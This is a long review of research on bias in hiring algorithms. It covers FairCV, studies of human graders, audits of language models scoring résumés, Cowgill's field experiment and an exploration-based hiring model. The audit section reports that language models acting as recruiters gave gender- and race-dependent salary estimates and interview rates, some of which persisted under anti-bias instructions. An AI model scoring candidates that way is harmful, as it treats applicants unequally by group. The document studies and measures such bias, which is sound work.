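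The masked words also show how hard it is to decide what counts as a proxy. "Husband" is unrelated to teaching ability, but "psychology" or "engineering" may describe what someone is qualified to teach. Masking the subject words did little harm here because the merit score does not depend on an applicant's subject, but a school hiring a physics teacher would need that information.

### What a uniform penalty leaves out

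FairCV shows that a model can learn to apply a penalty through a face or a biography, and that hiding group membership can prevent this. Its numbers are a poor guide to the size of the problem in real hiring, because the researchers created the penalty themselves and a shortlist of 100 from 4,800 magnifies its effect. A modest gap in average scores matters most at the top of a ranking. The ratio of 0.30 for the model with faces is far more extreme than the callback gaps that Braun and colleagues found for management jobs.

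Real reviewers also differ in whom they penalise and for what. Suppose half the applicants are women, and reviewers give women's work experience only half the weight they give men's. If gender is removed so that the model can't detect it, the model will learn about three quarters of the proper weight for everyone. Men and women may then do equally well on average, which hides the discrimination, but experienced applicants of both sexes will still rank too low.

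Another simplification is that merit in FairCVdb doesn't depend on gender or ethnicity. Isley and colleagues suspected that gender cues in their admissions files stood in for qualities that the other features missed. If the same is true of other real applications, removing those cues could discard some relevant evidence. FairCVdb also avoids the selective labels problem, because every applicant has a score.

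### Measuring how real reviewers differ

Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, studied real reviewers with the help of Aspiring Minds, a company that sells automated video interviews and employed two of the paper's five authors. They recruited 926 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each person assessed three of 100 recorded interviews with Indian job seekers, as text, audio or video, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each candidate.

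The reviewers also completed questionnaires measuring traits such as trust in their own feelings, the tendency to hold out for the best option, patriotism, belief in the superiority of their culture, and support for women's rights. The researchers then used regression to test which traits predicted higher or lower ratings. In both countries, reviewers who trusted their feelings gave higher ratings. Unexpectedly, so did reviewers with elitist views. Among the Americans, more patriotic reviewers gave lower ratings. In India, reviewers who expressed more support for women's rights gave lower ratings.

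The evidence is rough. Only 317 of the Indian participants passed the survey's attention checks, though the researchers report that including the others did not change the results. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of numeracy's effect. More importantly, a reviewer trait that raises everyone's ratings is different from discrimination. A generous reviewer who adds half a point to every applicant's score doesn't change their order, although applicants may gain or lose by chance when different people assess them. Discrimination requires the effect to vary with the applicant's group. The paper reports one such pattern, in which the effect of elitism depended strongly on the applicant's gender in India but not in the United States.

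Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that the company's software corrected several human biases, but their comparison can't show that its scores are fair. They subtracted each human rating from the software's score and found that the reviewers' traits now had the reverse effect. This shows that the software's score doesn't depend on who the human reviewer is, but the signs would reverse even if the software were biased. If elitist reviewers rate people half a point higher, and the software gives each interview the same score whoever else assesses it, then the software's score minus theirs must be about half a point lower.

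### Why correcting those differences leaves a shared bias

To clean its training data, the company already had at least three people rate each video and averaged their scores. It excluded reviewers whose ratings correlated poorly with the others' or differed from them by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale. This removes careless work, but if most reviewers mark down the same group, it may also exclude a fair reviewer for disagreeing with them.

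Teodorescu and colleagues propose a more ambitious correction. They treat each person's rating as the ideal grade plus that reviewer's bias, and the machine's as the ideal grade plus the machine's bias. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown ideal grade:

machine's score − reviewer's rating = machine's bias − reviewer's bias

The next step is to take the reviewers who score lowest on the bias-related traits, such as the lowest 5 per cent and then the lowest 10 per cent, and see where the average difference settles as the traits approach zero. If those reviewers have almost no bias, the remaining difference is the machine's own bias, which the company can subtract.

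The method, which the paper describes as preliminary, had not yet been tested. It assumes that the machine's bias is the same for every candidate, so it would not detect a machine that takes ten points off women and none off men. It also assumes that someone with a low score on the questionnaires has no bias, although people may discriminate for reasons the questionnaires don't cover, or may not answer honestly.

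A simpler correction is to adjust for how strict each reviewer is, but it has a similar limit. Suppose one reviewer gives men 7 and equally able women 6, and a stricter reviewer gives them 5 and 4. Subtracting each reviewer's average leaves both with +0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, so the reviewers now agree perfectly, but the one-point gap remains. A third reviewer who rated both groups the same would reveal a disagreement, but the ratings alone couldn't show who was right. In FairCV, the ratings can be checked against a true score. An employer would need something from outside the ratings, such as a test result or a reliable measure of later performance.

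### Language models without an employer's ratings

An employer can also use a general language model to assess résumés instead of relying on its own reviewers' ratings. Researchers audit such models by adapting the correspondence study, putting the model in the employer's place.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to act as a recruiter or a senior human resources expert and estimate a salary. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

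Part of that gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. A model could also favour one group when estimating salaries and another when deciding whom to interview.

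Other audits have found preferences in the opposite direction. According to Keita and colleagues, An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates, even when the prompts included simple instructions to avoid bias.

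The employers that Braun and colleagues tested favoured White men for management jobs. A model that favours Black and female candidates is unlikely to have learned that preference by copying employers like these, so recruiters' labels are only one possible source of bias. The audits don't identify the others, which might include the model's training text, the ratings its developer used to shape its answers, or the wording of the prompt. An employer that switches to a general model would have to test for gaps in both directions and repeat the test when it changed the model or the task.

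### Matching a model to recruiters' preferences

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, propose a way to compare a model's preferences with those of recruiters. The researchers work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, paired every profile with every description, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to give each pair a hiring score out of 10. Because the attributes varied independently, a regression could estimate the implicit weight the model gave to each.

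Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and a poor match in technical skills lowered it by 0.7. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man changed the average score by 0.002 points or less, which was not statistically significant. Small differences appeared in combination with other attributes. For example, having no record on the platform lowered the scores of men with Arabic names by an extra 0.07 points. The researchers also found signs that demographic attributes mattered more when the model ranked candidates side by side, so a test that scores candidates separately may understate the bias in a ranking.

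The comparison with human recruiters has not yet been run. Hoffmann and colleagues propose to show recruiters the same invented profiles and use their ratings to determine the real recommendations they later receive, which gives the recruiters a reason to answer honestly. The same regression would then estimate the recruiters' weights. Without those results, it is unknown whether Gemini weights experience as Malt's recruiters do or treats Arabic names more fairly than they do.

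The comparison would also show which biases the model would learn if an employer tuned it to agree with recruiters. Suppose the recruiters took 0.3 points off for an Arabic name. The model now gives such a name almost no weight, but successful tuning would make it deduct the same amount, about what Gemini now deducts when a candidate knows a closely related technology instead of the required one. This tuning would repeat the FairCV experiment with real reviewers' bias in place of the invented penalty.

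Hoffmann and colleagues leave open how to align a model with recruiters without copying their biases, but suggest filtering the examples or adding a fairness goal to the training. An employer might copy the recruiters' weights for skills and experience and keep the weights for names at zero. That would exclude the direct penalty, but some of the other attributes also depend on human judgement. A freelancer's reputation on the platform, for example, comes partly from earlier clients' ratings. If those clients were biased, a model that gives reputation a large weight could still pass their bias on.

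## Cowgill's field experiment: when an algorithm corrects the screeners it learned from

The models in the FairCV experiments learned a penalty because the researchers had put it into the scores. An employer can instead train a model on an outcome label, such as whether the applicant passes an interview. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), the economist Bo Cowgill studies a company that did this. He sets out a theory of when such a model will correct the bias of the people who screened its training examples, and reports an experiment in which the company let its model overrule those screeners.

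The theory depends on the screeners being inconsistent. Nobody learns how a certain kind of applicant would do in interviews unless the screeners let some through by accident.

### How a screener's accidents become evidence

In the theory, a screener chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate passes with probability p₁ and the weaker with probability p₀, and the screener earns a reward r if the chosen person passes. The bias, b, is the extra satisfaction the screener gets from picking the weaker type. The noise, η, stands for random influences on judgement, such as the weather or a sports result, which average zero and have nothing to do with ability. The screener picks the stronger candidate when

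r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b

A screener makes the right choice with probability q. Cowgill considers screeners who are right no more than half the time, so q runs from 0 to 0.5. If the bias outweighs the reward and there is no noise, q is 0. Noise raises q because it is sometimes large enough to overcome the bias. The noise can also come from differences between screeners, if applications are assigned to them at random.

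An engineer then receives the records of many such choices. Each record shows the candidate's type and a 1 if the candidate got an offer. Everyone else has a 0, whether they failed the interview or never had one. A model trained on these records learns two averages:

score of the stronger type = q × p₁

score of the weaker type = (1 − q) × p₀

It then always picks the type with the higher score, which is the stronger type if q is greater than p₀ / (p₀ + p₁). *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) derives this threshold in an earlier version of the theory.

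Suppose the stronger type passes 60 per cent of interviews and the weaker type 40 per cent. The threshold is then 0.4.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the stronger type | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Score of the weaker type | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Type the model picks | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Pass rate of the screener's choices | 40% | 46% | 49% |
| Pass rate of the model's choices | 40% | 40% | 60% |

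At q = 0.45 the model corrects the bias, even though the screeners chose wrongly more often than not. At q = 0.3 the model does worse than the screeners. The stronger candidate's chance of an interview falls from 30 per cent to zero, because the model applies the screeners' usual preference every time.

Even a successful correction is incomplete. At q = 0.45, the stronger type's score is 1.23 times the weaker type's, but the true ratio of pass rates is 1.5. Cowgill shows that the two ratios match only if the screeners choose at random. A real model weighs each trait against many others, so a stronger candidate could still rank below someone with slightly better grades.

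The threshold also depends on how much performance the employer loses to the bias. With pass rates of 80 and 20 per cent, it is only 0.2, so a little noise is enough. With 55 and 45 per cent, it is 0.45. Cowgill sometimes says that large biases need less noise, but that is true only if "large" refers to the performance lost. A stronger preference for the weaker type lowers q, so more noise is needed.

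If two groups are equally able and pass equally often, the threshold is 0.5, and any bias keeps q below it. The model would then always pick the favoured group, however erratic the screeners were. In this theory, the model can correct the screeners' bias only when it is against candidates who are better than the people chosen ahead of them.

### Why it matters how the records treat people nobody interviewed

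The threshold exists because the records count people who were not interviewed as failures. The same screeners (q = 0.3) would produce a different model if the engineer chose a different label.

| Label | Stronger type | Weaker type | Type the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed or not | 0.30 | 0.70 | Weaker |
| Passed, with everyone else a failure | 0.18 | 0.28 | Weaker |
| Passed, among those interviewed | 0.60 | 0.40 | Stronger |

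The first is an imitation label. It favours the weaker type whenever q is below 0.5, and noise in the screeners' choices can't correct that. The last is a pure outcome label, which favours the stronger type whenever q is above zero.

Training on that last label can overcorrect, though. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) analyses what happens when the human decision-maker sees something useful that the records leave out. Suppose recruiters demand more of women than of men, and judge both partly on a portfolio that the database doesn't store. The women they interview will have unusually good portfolios, and will pass more often than men with the same recorded qualifications. A model trained only on interviewed people will associate being a woman with passing, and will rate other women too highly. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, because the model favours a group more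 when the decision-maker is more prejudiced against it. They also show that the reversal can disappear, and the model can inherit the bias, if it is trained to predict the human decision or to treat everyone who wasn't selected as having failed.

Cowgill's model counts them as zeros, so more prejudice does lower the stronger type's score. Cowgill compares the algorithm with the screeners, and it can still choose better than they do. He also assumes that screeners see nothing useful beyond the records. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the firm's profits under the two extreme labels. Predicting qualification among accepted applicants is more profitable when the human's prejudice is below a certain level, and predicting the human's decision is more profitable above it.

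### Erratic screeners and consistent experts

A consistent expert can therefore be a worse source of training data than an erratic screener. Suppose both have the same bias, but the expert's steadier judgement gives a q of 0.3 and the screener's changing moods give 0.45. A model trained on the expert's choices preserves the bias, while one trained on the screener's corrects it. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are less noisy than other people but more biased, in favour of their own area of expertise.

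An employer would probably choose the expert's records anyway, because the expert's decisions are easier to predict. A model trained on them would agree with the expert 70 per cent of the time. The model trained on the erratic screener's records, which corrects the bias, would agree with that screener only 45 per cent of the time. At St George's, close agreement with the assessors persuaded administrators that the program worked. Cowgill's theory suggests that engineers who avoid data that models fit poorly will also avoid the cases where a model could reduce bias most.

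Careless rating is not useful in itself. In Cowgill's theory, the erratic screener also picks better candidates, because the stronger type is selected only by accident. In practice, an expert might judge most qualities better than an erratic screener and still misjudge the one trait they are prejudiced about. An accidental selection is informative only if the candidate is then interviewed. If reviewers only rate recorded interviews, as in the study by Teodorescu and colleagues, their inconsistency adds no evidence about who would have done well.

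Accidental interviews are also an inefficient way to experiment, because they depend on the screeners' moods. A company could learn more by deliberately interviewing some applicants it would normally reject. If it instead hands screening to a consistent model, it can no longer learn from accidental interviews either.

### What the company did

The experiment took place at a large multinational company and covered one job, software engineer, in one location. Candidates applied through a website, and a screener read their résumés. Those who got through had a phone interview and then a series of meetings with employees, who mostly chose their own questions. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so candidates weren't competing for a fixed number of places.

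Its engineers trained the model on several hundred thousand applications for the job, covering four years. Each application had over a million variables, including education, past employers, listed skills and the number of times each word appeared. The engineers generally left out names and demographic data. They counted an application as a success if it had led to an offer, and they made no adjustment for candidates whom screeners had rejected before the interview.

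Over about a year the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these 800 for a guaranteed interview. The other half went through ordinary screening, along with everyone the model had scored below 10 per cent. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the database entry for each guaranteed interview looked as if a screener had chosen the applicant.

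The guarantee raised the share of machine-approved applicants who got an interview from about 50 per cent to about 80 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent withdrew. The extra 30 per cent are people whom the model approved but a screener would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. Cowgill could measure their performance without identifying them, by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews. If each half had 400 people, for example, the guarantee would have produced 120 more interviews, and the reported pass rate of 37 per cent for these applicants would mean about 44 more offers.

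Applicants picked only by the model were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer, and 12 per cent less likely to show signs of a competing one when they negotiated. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. When Cowgill limited the model to the same number of interviews as the screeners, its advantage grew.

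The draft doesn't make clear whether 14 per cent is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. The applicants whom both had picked would have passed about 32 per cent of the time if it is relative, and about 23 per cent if it is in percentage points. Surprisingly, applicants with one approval did better than those with two in either case.

### Which applicants gained

Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of "non-traditional" candidates and that the gains in productivity came from them. His introduction includes in this group women, racial minorities, and applicants without a referral, an elite degree, previous work experience or a job at a competitor. The abstract's shorter list includes applicants without referrals, elite degrees or experience, but not women or racial minorities. The March 2020 draft gives no figures for any of these groups, because the section on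 differences between them is only a heading.

The evidence is therefore weakest on race and sex. Cowgill suggests that screeners may be inconsistent enough about a college major or a grade average for a model to correct them, but too consistent about race or gender. Women and minorities could still gain indirectly. If screeners overvalue referrals and famous colleges, and fewer applicants from these groups have them, a model that weights both correctly will help these groups without any information about sex or race.

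Most of the benefit came from a handful of variables. Cowgill found that a simple linear formula could recover 70 to 90 per cent of it, so the screeners' main problem was weighing a few facts badly. Interviewers rated the model's candidates higher for leadership and cultural fit, but not for general aptitude. People usually expect a human to judge these qualities of leadership and fit better, but ratings of them are also the most open to an interviewer's own preferences.

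### What the screeners added

The company also tested a form of human review. Before applicants with a guaranteed interview were interviewed, screeners saw their applications, learned that the algorithm had suggested an interview, and said whether they agreed. Excluding withdrawals, they agreed in 85 per cent of cases. Screeners who judged the comparison group without knowing the algorithm's recommendation approved 60 per cent. Knowing the recommendation cut rejections by about five-eighths, although nobody had told the screeners how the algorithm worked or how well it performed.

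The screeners were deferring to the algorithm, which here happened to favour better candidates, but they had no way to know that. If the company had trained its model on more consistent screeners and so preserved their bias, the screeners in this experiment might have agreed with it just as readily. In the company's files, an 85 per cent agreement rate would look like independent confirmation, although the rate was 60 per cent when screeners judged independently. However, the candidates were already guaranteed an interview, so disagreeing would have changed nothing. Screeners might have been more careful if their answers had decided who was interviewed.

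The screeners also rated these applicants from 1 to 5. On their own, the ratings somewhat predicted who would pass the interview, but when Cowgill combined them with the model's score, nearly all the weight went to the score and the ratings added nothing. Even on their own, the ratings didn't predict who would accept an offer, and he found no group of candidates for whom human judgement did better than the model.

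The ratings' modest success is hard to reconcile with the main result. If screeners could tell to some extent which machine-approved applicants would pass, the applicants they rejected should have passed less often than the ones they approved, but they passed more often. The screeners who gave the ratings knew the algorithm's assessment, while those who made the rejections didn't. The draft doesn't explain the discrepancy.

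### A negative weight can go with a gain

Cowgill argues that auditors who inspect a model's weights may misjudge its effect on people with a given trait. The weight on a trait is the amount it adds to or subtracts from a candidate's score. The model's effect is the change in those people's chance of selection when it replaces the previous method.

Suppose an applicant has no work experience but would otherwise score 70, and the cut-off for an interview is 65. Screeners deduct ten points for inexperience, so the applicant scores 60 and is rejected. The model deducts four, so the applicant scores 66 and gets an interview. The model's weight on inexperience is negative, but inexperienced applicants still do better under the model than under the screeners. If an auditor saw the negative weight and had the software switched off, these applicants would lose ten points again instead of four.

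The formal proof supports a weaker claim than the one made in the paper's text. Cowgill works through two cases, which can be illustrated with the pass rates used above. When q = 0.3, the weight on the stronger type is −0.10 and its chance of selection falls by 30 percentage points. When q = 0.45, the weight is +0.05 and the chance rises by 55 points. In both cases, the weight and the effect differ greatly in size but have the same sign. They have opposite signs only in a case like the one with inexperience, where the humans penalised a trait more than the model does. The introduction to the 2020 paper reports that weights and effects often had opposite signs at the company, but the section meant to show this is another heading with no text under it.

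The negative weight that Amazon's model gave the word "women's" doesn't establish whether women would have done better or worse with Amazon's recruiters. Finding out would require comparing the model's and the recruiters' decisions on the same applicants.

If an algorithm takes four points off a woman's score for her sex, it still treats her worse than an equally qualified man, even if a recruiter would have taken off ten. A vendor can hide that penalty by advertising only the improvement over more biased human screeners. To find it, an auditor needs the algorithm's weights or a test that changes one trait at a time. The auditor also needs selection rates under both methods to see who gained from the switch.

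### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment gave some applicants an extra chance but never let the model reject anyone, since people it scored below 10 per cent still went to a human screener. About 30 per cent of the company's hires from this pool came from the 800 applicants the model approved, and about 70 per cent came from applicants below its cut-off. Cowgill explains that the company set the cut-off to suit the number of interviews it could handle, and a lower one would have included more of the people hired. Still, the results are more direct evidence for adding a model's choices to the screeners' than for replacing the screeners.

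The interviewers' verdicts are another difficulty because they supplied both the training label and the main measure of success. The interviewers didn't know who had picked a candidate, but they could see and hear the person, so their verdicts could still be biased. Cowgill extends the theory to interviewers who undervalue the stronger type's results by a fraction δ, which lowers that type's score to q × p₁ × (1 − δ). With pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent, no amount of noise in the screening can correct the bias once δ reaches one third. At q = 0.45, a δ of about 19 per cent is enough to undo the correction.

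If the interviewers shared the screeners' prejudices, the candidates whom screeners had rejected did well despite that bias, which would make the result more impressive. But the model could have missed other good applicants because past interviewers had underrated people like them. The productivity figures help somewhat because they don't depend on an interviewer's opinion. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, but the company reviewed each contribution and didn't reward staff for volume.

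The paper is also unfinished. Besides the missing sections, the section on the role of noise is empty, so the claim that inconsistent screening produced the gains is supported only by a summary in the introduction. Some comparisons, including the one with applicants whom only humans picked, have "X%" in place of a number. In his academic CV, Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper, but the May 2026 version, Cowgill (2026), doesn't include it among his publications, papers under review or work in progress.

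Later experiments with other tools also found that software could outperform recruiters. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with a video interview run by AI. In the final human interview, 54 per cent of those from the AI process passed, compared with 34 per cent of the others. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that supplied the tool. *A Brave New World of Hiring* avoided relying on one company's interviewers by following applicants' later careers, and found that an AI assessment predicted success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did. Both tools collected new information by interviewing applicants, whereas Cowgill's model only reweighted what was already on the résumé. These experiments therefore can't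 show whether a model can learn to correct its screeners by using the inconsistency in their decisions.

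## A Fortune 500 firm's records: learning only from the applicants recruiters picked

Outcome labels exist only for the applicants someone let through, which is called the selective labels problem. In Cowgill's theory, inconsistent screeners accidentally supply some of the missing outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used a large US company's hiring records to test a rule designed to obtain them.

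### How a small sample becomes a lasting disadvantage

Suppose applicants come from a large group and a small group, and 20 per cent of each would be hired if interviewed. Recruiters have interviewed 1,000 people from the large group and hired 200, but they have interviewed only ten from the small group. On average two of those ten would be hired, but with so few people there is a 38 per cent chance that only one or none is.

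If one does, a model estimates a success rate of 20 per cent for the large group and 10 per cent for the small one. If the employer interviews only applicants from the group with the higher estimate, it gets no new outcomes for the small group, so that group's estimate stays at 10 per cent however many of its members apply.

If three of the ten had succeeded instead, the employer would have interviewed more people like them, and the estimate would have fallen from 30 per cent towards 20. Overestimates therefore tend to disappear, while underestimates persist. Biased recruiters can start this process by interviewing few people from a group, and the process can continue after those recruiters leave.

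In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) analysed a hiring market in which firms consider only the current hire. Firms kept underestimating minority workers because they rarely hired them, and even a slight imbalance in group size frequently had this effect. Komiyama and Noda propose temporary remedies, including a hiring subsidy and the Rooney Rule, an American football policy requiring teams to interview minority candidates for senior posts. Missing outcomes also make fairness hard to measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness.

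### The firm's records and the label

Li and colleagues analysed 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in data science, data analysis, business analysis and finance. Recruiters read the applications and rejected 95 per cent without meeting the applicants. The rest were interviewed, often about a practical business problem, and those who passed met potential managers. The hiring team then graded the candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and voted on whether to make an offer. About one in ten interviewees was hired.

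Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants and under 5 per cent of hires. The company hired about 0.6 per cent of applicants, or roughly 530 people, so fewer than 30 of them were Black or Hispanic. A model that has to learn which Black and Hispanic applicants succeed would have very few examples.

The label, "hired if interviewed", was 1 for interviewees who received and accepted an offer and 0 for those who didn't. Unlike Cowgill's company, Li and colleagues trained only on applicants who had been interviewed.

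### Two rules for choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues trained their models on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then applied them to the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018. Both models used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with education, work history, type of job, race and gender as inputs. The models made the same predictions on the first day and differed only in how they used those predictions to choose applicants.

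The standard model interviews an applicant when

predicted chance of hire > cut-off

The exploring model interviews an applicant when

predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × B > cut-off

B is a bonus for uncertainty, and the multiplier of 1.96 makes the total the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Computer scientists call this kind of rule an upper confidence bound. It addresses the wider problem of choosing between what looks best now and what would teach more, known as a bandit problem after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The researchers set the cut-offs so that each model picked as many people each month as the recruiters had.

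The bonus is

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average list, and V adds up how much the characteristics vary among the people in the training data. Someone with an unusual characteristic gets a large bonus. For example, with one yes-or-no characteristic and 1,000 past interviewees, the bonus B for a person with the characteristic is 0.31 if ten interviewees shared it and 0.05 if 300 did. As more people with a characteristic enter the training data, V grows and the bonus shrinks.

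In the earlier example, a simpler version of the rule would add 1.96 standard errors to each group's estimated success rate. This gives 22.5 per cent for the large group and 28.6 per cent for the small one, so the small group would get the next interviews. If its true success rate is 20 per cent, further interviews will let the employer discover this. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the upper limit would fall to 20.7 per cent after three successes in 30 interviews, and the employer would go back to the large group. A quota would keep places open for the small group in either case.

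### Who would have got an interview

| | All applicants | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired if interviewed | unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models would have picked applicants who were far more likely to get the job than those the recruiters picked. The standard model would have cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it. Over the 16 months, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models' hire rates, so exploring lowered the hire rate little, if at all.

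The recruiters' selection rate for Black and Hispanic applicants works out at 0.60 times the rate for White applicants, already below 0.8. Under the standard model, the ratio falls to 0.22. The exploring model selects Asian applicants at only 0.40 times the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. Asian applicants were common in the data, so they earned a smaller bonus. An employer using this model would be treating applicants differently by race, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is legally contentious.

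The standard model may have passed over Black and Hispanic applicants for reasons beyond having few outcomes for them. They had 9.4 per cent of interviews in the later period but under 5 per cent of hires overall. Unless their share of interviews was much lower in the earlier years, they were hired about half as often as the average interviewee. The model had less evidence about them than in the example above, and that evidence was also less favourable.

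An August 2020 draft by Li and colleagues includes a standard model that was trained once and never updated, which is how many firms use such tools. It reduced the Black and Hispanic share to about 2 per cent, and its estimated hire rate was 15 per cent. The updated standard model had a share of 5 per cent and a hire rate of 30 per cent, while the exploring model had a share of 23 per cent and a hire rate of 25 per cent. The estimates have changed slightly since then, but the pattern is the same.

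### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The demographic figures are simple counts, since every applicant's details were on file. The hire rates are harder to determine because the models picked many people whom recruiters had rejected, so Li and colleagues estimated those rates in three ways.

The simplest test is whether interviewees with higher scores got the job more often. They did, for both models. This test doesn't require guessing at missing outcomes, but it assumes that the pattern among interviewees also holds for everyone else. If recruiters are good at removing hopeless applicants, the test can't show it, because those applicants were never interviewed.

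The figures of 32 and 27 per cent come from reweighting, which uses interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who had no interview. Suppose a model picks 100 applicants. Forty have a profile that recruiters rarely chose, and recruiters interviewed four of them and hired one. The other 60 have a more popular profile, and recruiters interviewed 30 of them and hired six. Each interviewee with the less popular profile counts as ten applicants and each with the more popular profile counts as two, so the estimate is 10 + 12 = 22 hires if all 100 were interviewed.

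This method assumes that every kind of applicant the model picks had some chance of an interview, which Li and colleagues checked. It also assumes that recruiters didn't use information missing from the data to pick the better people among applicants with the same profile. They had little opportunity to, because the company's software reduced applications to a fixed set of fields and recruiters generally saw no cover letters. However, recruiters did see university names, while the models had only each university's rank and region.

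The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test that assumption. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the strict ones' interviewees should have been more likely to get the job than the lenient ones', but they were not.

Random assignment also allowed a third estimate, for borderline applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these, 8.5 per cent of those in the top half of the standard model's scores got the job, compared with 5.6 per cent in the bottom half. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 per cent. This method accounts for hidden differences between applicants, but it assumes that lenient recruiters would also pass anyone a strict one would. Li and colleagues found that the two kinds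 of recruiter had similar preferences, with a correlation of 0.69 between the scores that models of each would give. Applicants with higher scores were hired more often under both models, but the gaps are about as large as their standard errors, so this is much weaker support than the reweighted figures suggest.

### A model that copies the recruiters

To compare the recruiters' preferences with the models', Li and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a recruiter had chosen to interview an applicant. It could learn from all 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, since the firm had a recorded decision for each of them.

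This model scored higher than the standard model on the usual measure of accuracy because it had the easier task of predicting recruiters' choices rather than hires. It ranked a random interviewee above a random rejected applicant 77 per cent of the time, while the standard model ranked a random hire above an unsuccessful interviewee 64 per cent of the time.

The result reversed when Li and colleagues used both models to pick the top half of the real interviewees from 2018 and 2019. Of the people whom only the recruiter-copying model picked, 7.5 per cent got the job, compared with 16.7 per cent of those whom only the standard model picked. The exploring model beat the recruiter-copying model by a similar margin. Interviewees whom the recruiter-copying model scored higher were also slightly less likely to be hired.

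That comparison is somewhat unfair to the recruiters. It includes only applicants a real recruiter had already picked, so those with low scores from the copy may have been picked for strengths it couldn't detect. The test with strict and lenient recruiters suggests that such strengths mattered little, but it can't rule them out for every applicant.

There is no sign in the records that recruiters were looking for people who would do well in the job, even if they were less likely to accept an offer or impress the interviewers. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those whom the copy scored higher were less likely to get the top rating. However, this sample is small, everyone in it had made it through the whole hiring process, and the ratings are themselves supervisors' opinions.

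### Hiding race and gender, and setting quotas

Li and colleagues also ran the exploring model with race, ethnicity and gender removed from both the prediction and the bonus. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' 9.4 per cent and close to the groups' share of applicants. The estimated hire rate fell only slightly. Asian applicants made up 63 per cent of those selected for interview and White applicants 23 per cent. Once the model had no data showing that Asian applicants belonged to the largest group, their less common work and educational backgrounds gave them larger bonuses.

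Hiding gender or race from a model can help or hurt a group, depending on how the model uses the information. In the FairCV experiments, hiding gender helped women because the models had learned to penalize them for it. Here, hiding race led the exploring model to select fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, because it had been giving them a bonus for being rare. The version without race still had proxies for it, such as the part of the world where an applicant had studied.

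The standard model's estimated hire rate fell from 32 to about 10 per cent when a quota required its selections to match the make-up of the applicant pool in each batch of 100 applications. Li and colleagues explain that strong minority applicants don't arrive evenly, so a fixed number of places per batch is too many at some times and too few at others, but this can't explain the whole drop. Black and Hispanic applicants filled about 19 per cent of the places under the quota. Even if none of them had got the job, the overall rate would have been about 26 per cent if the other applicants had done as well as before. The result is therefore better evidence against this quota than against quotas in general.

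### What past records can't settle

Neither model affected who got an interview. If the reweighted estimate is right, the standard model's 2,275 picks would have produced about 730 hires instead of 230. The company may not have had that many vacancies, and interviewers who met so many strong candidates might have raised their standards. Li and colleagues add that an exploring firm gains partly by finding people its competitors overlook, an advantage that would shrink if the competitors explored too.

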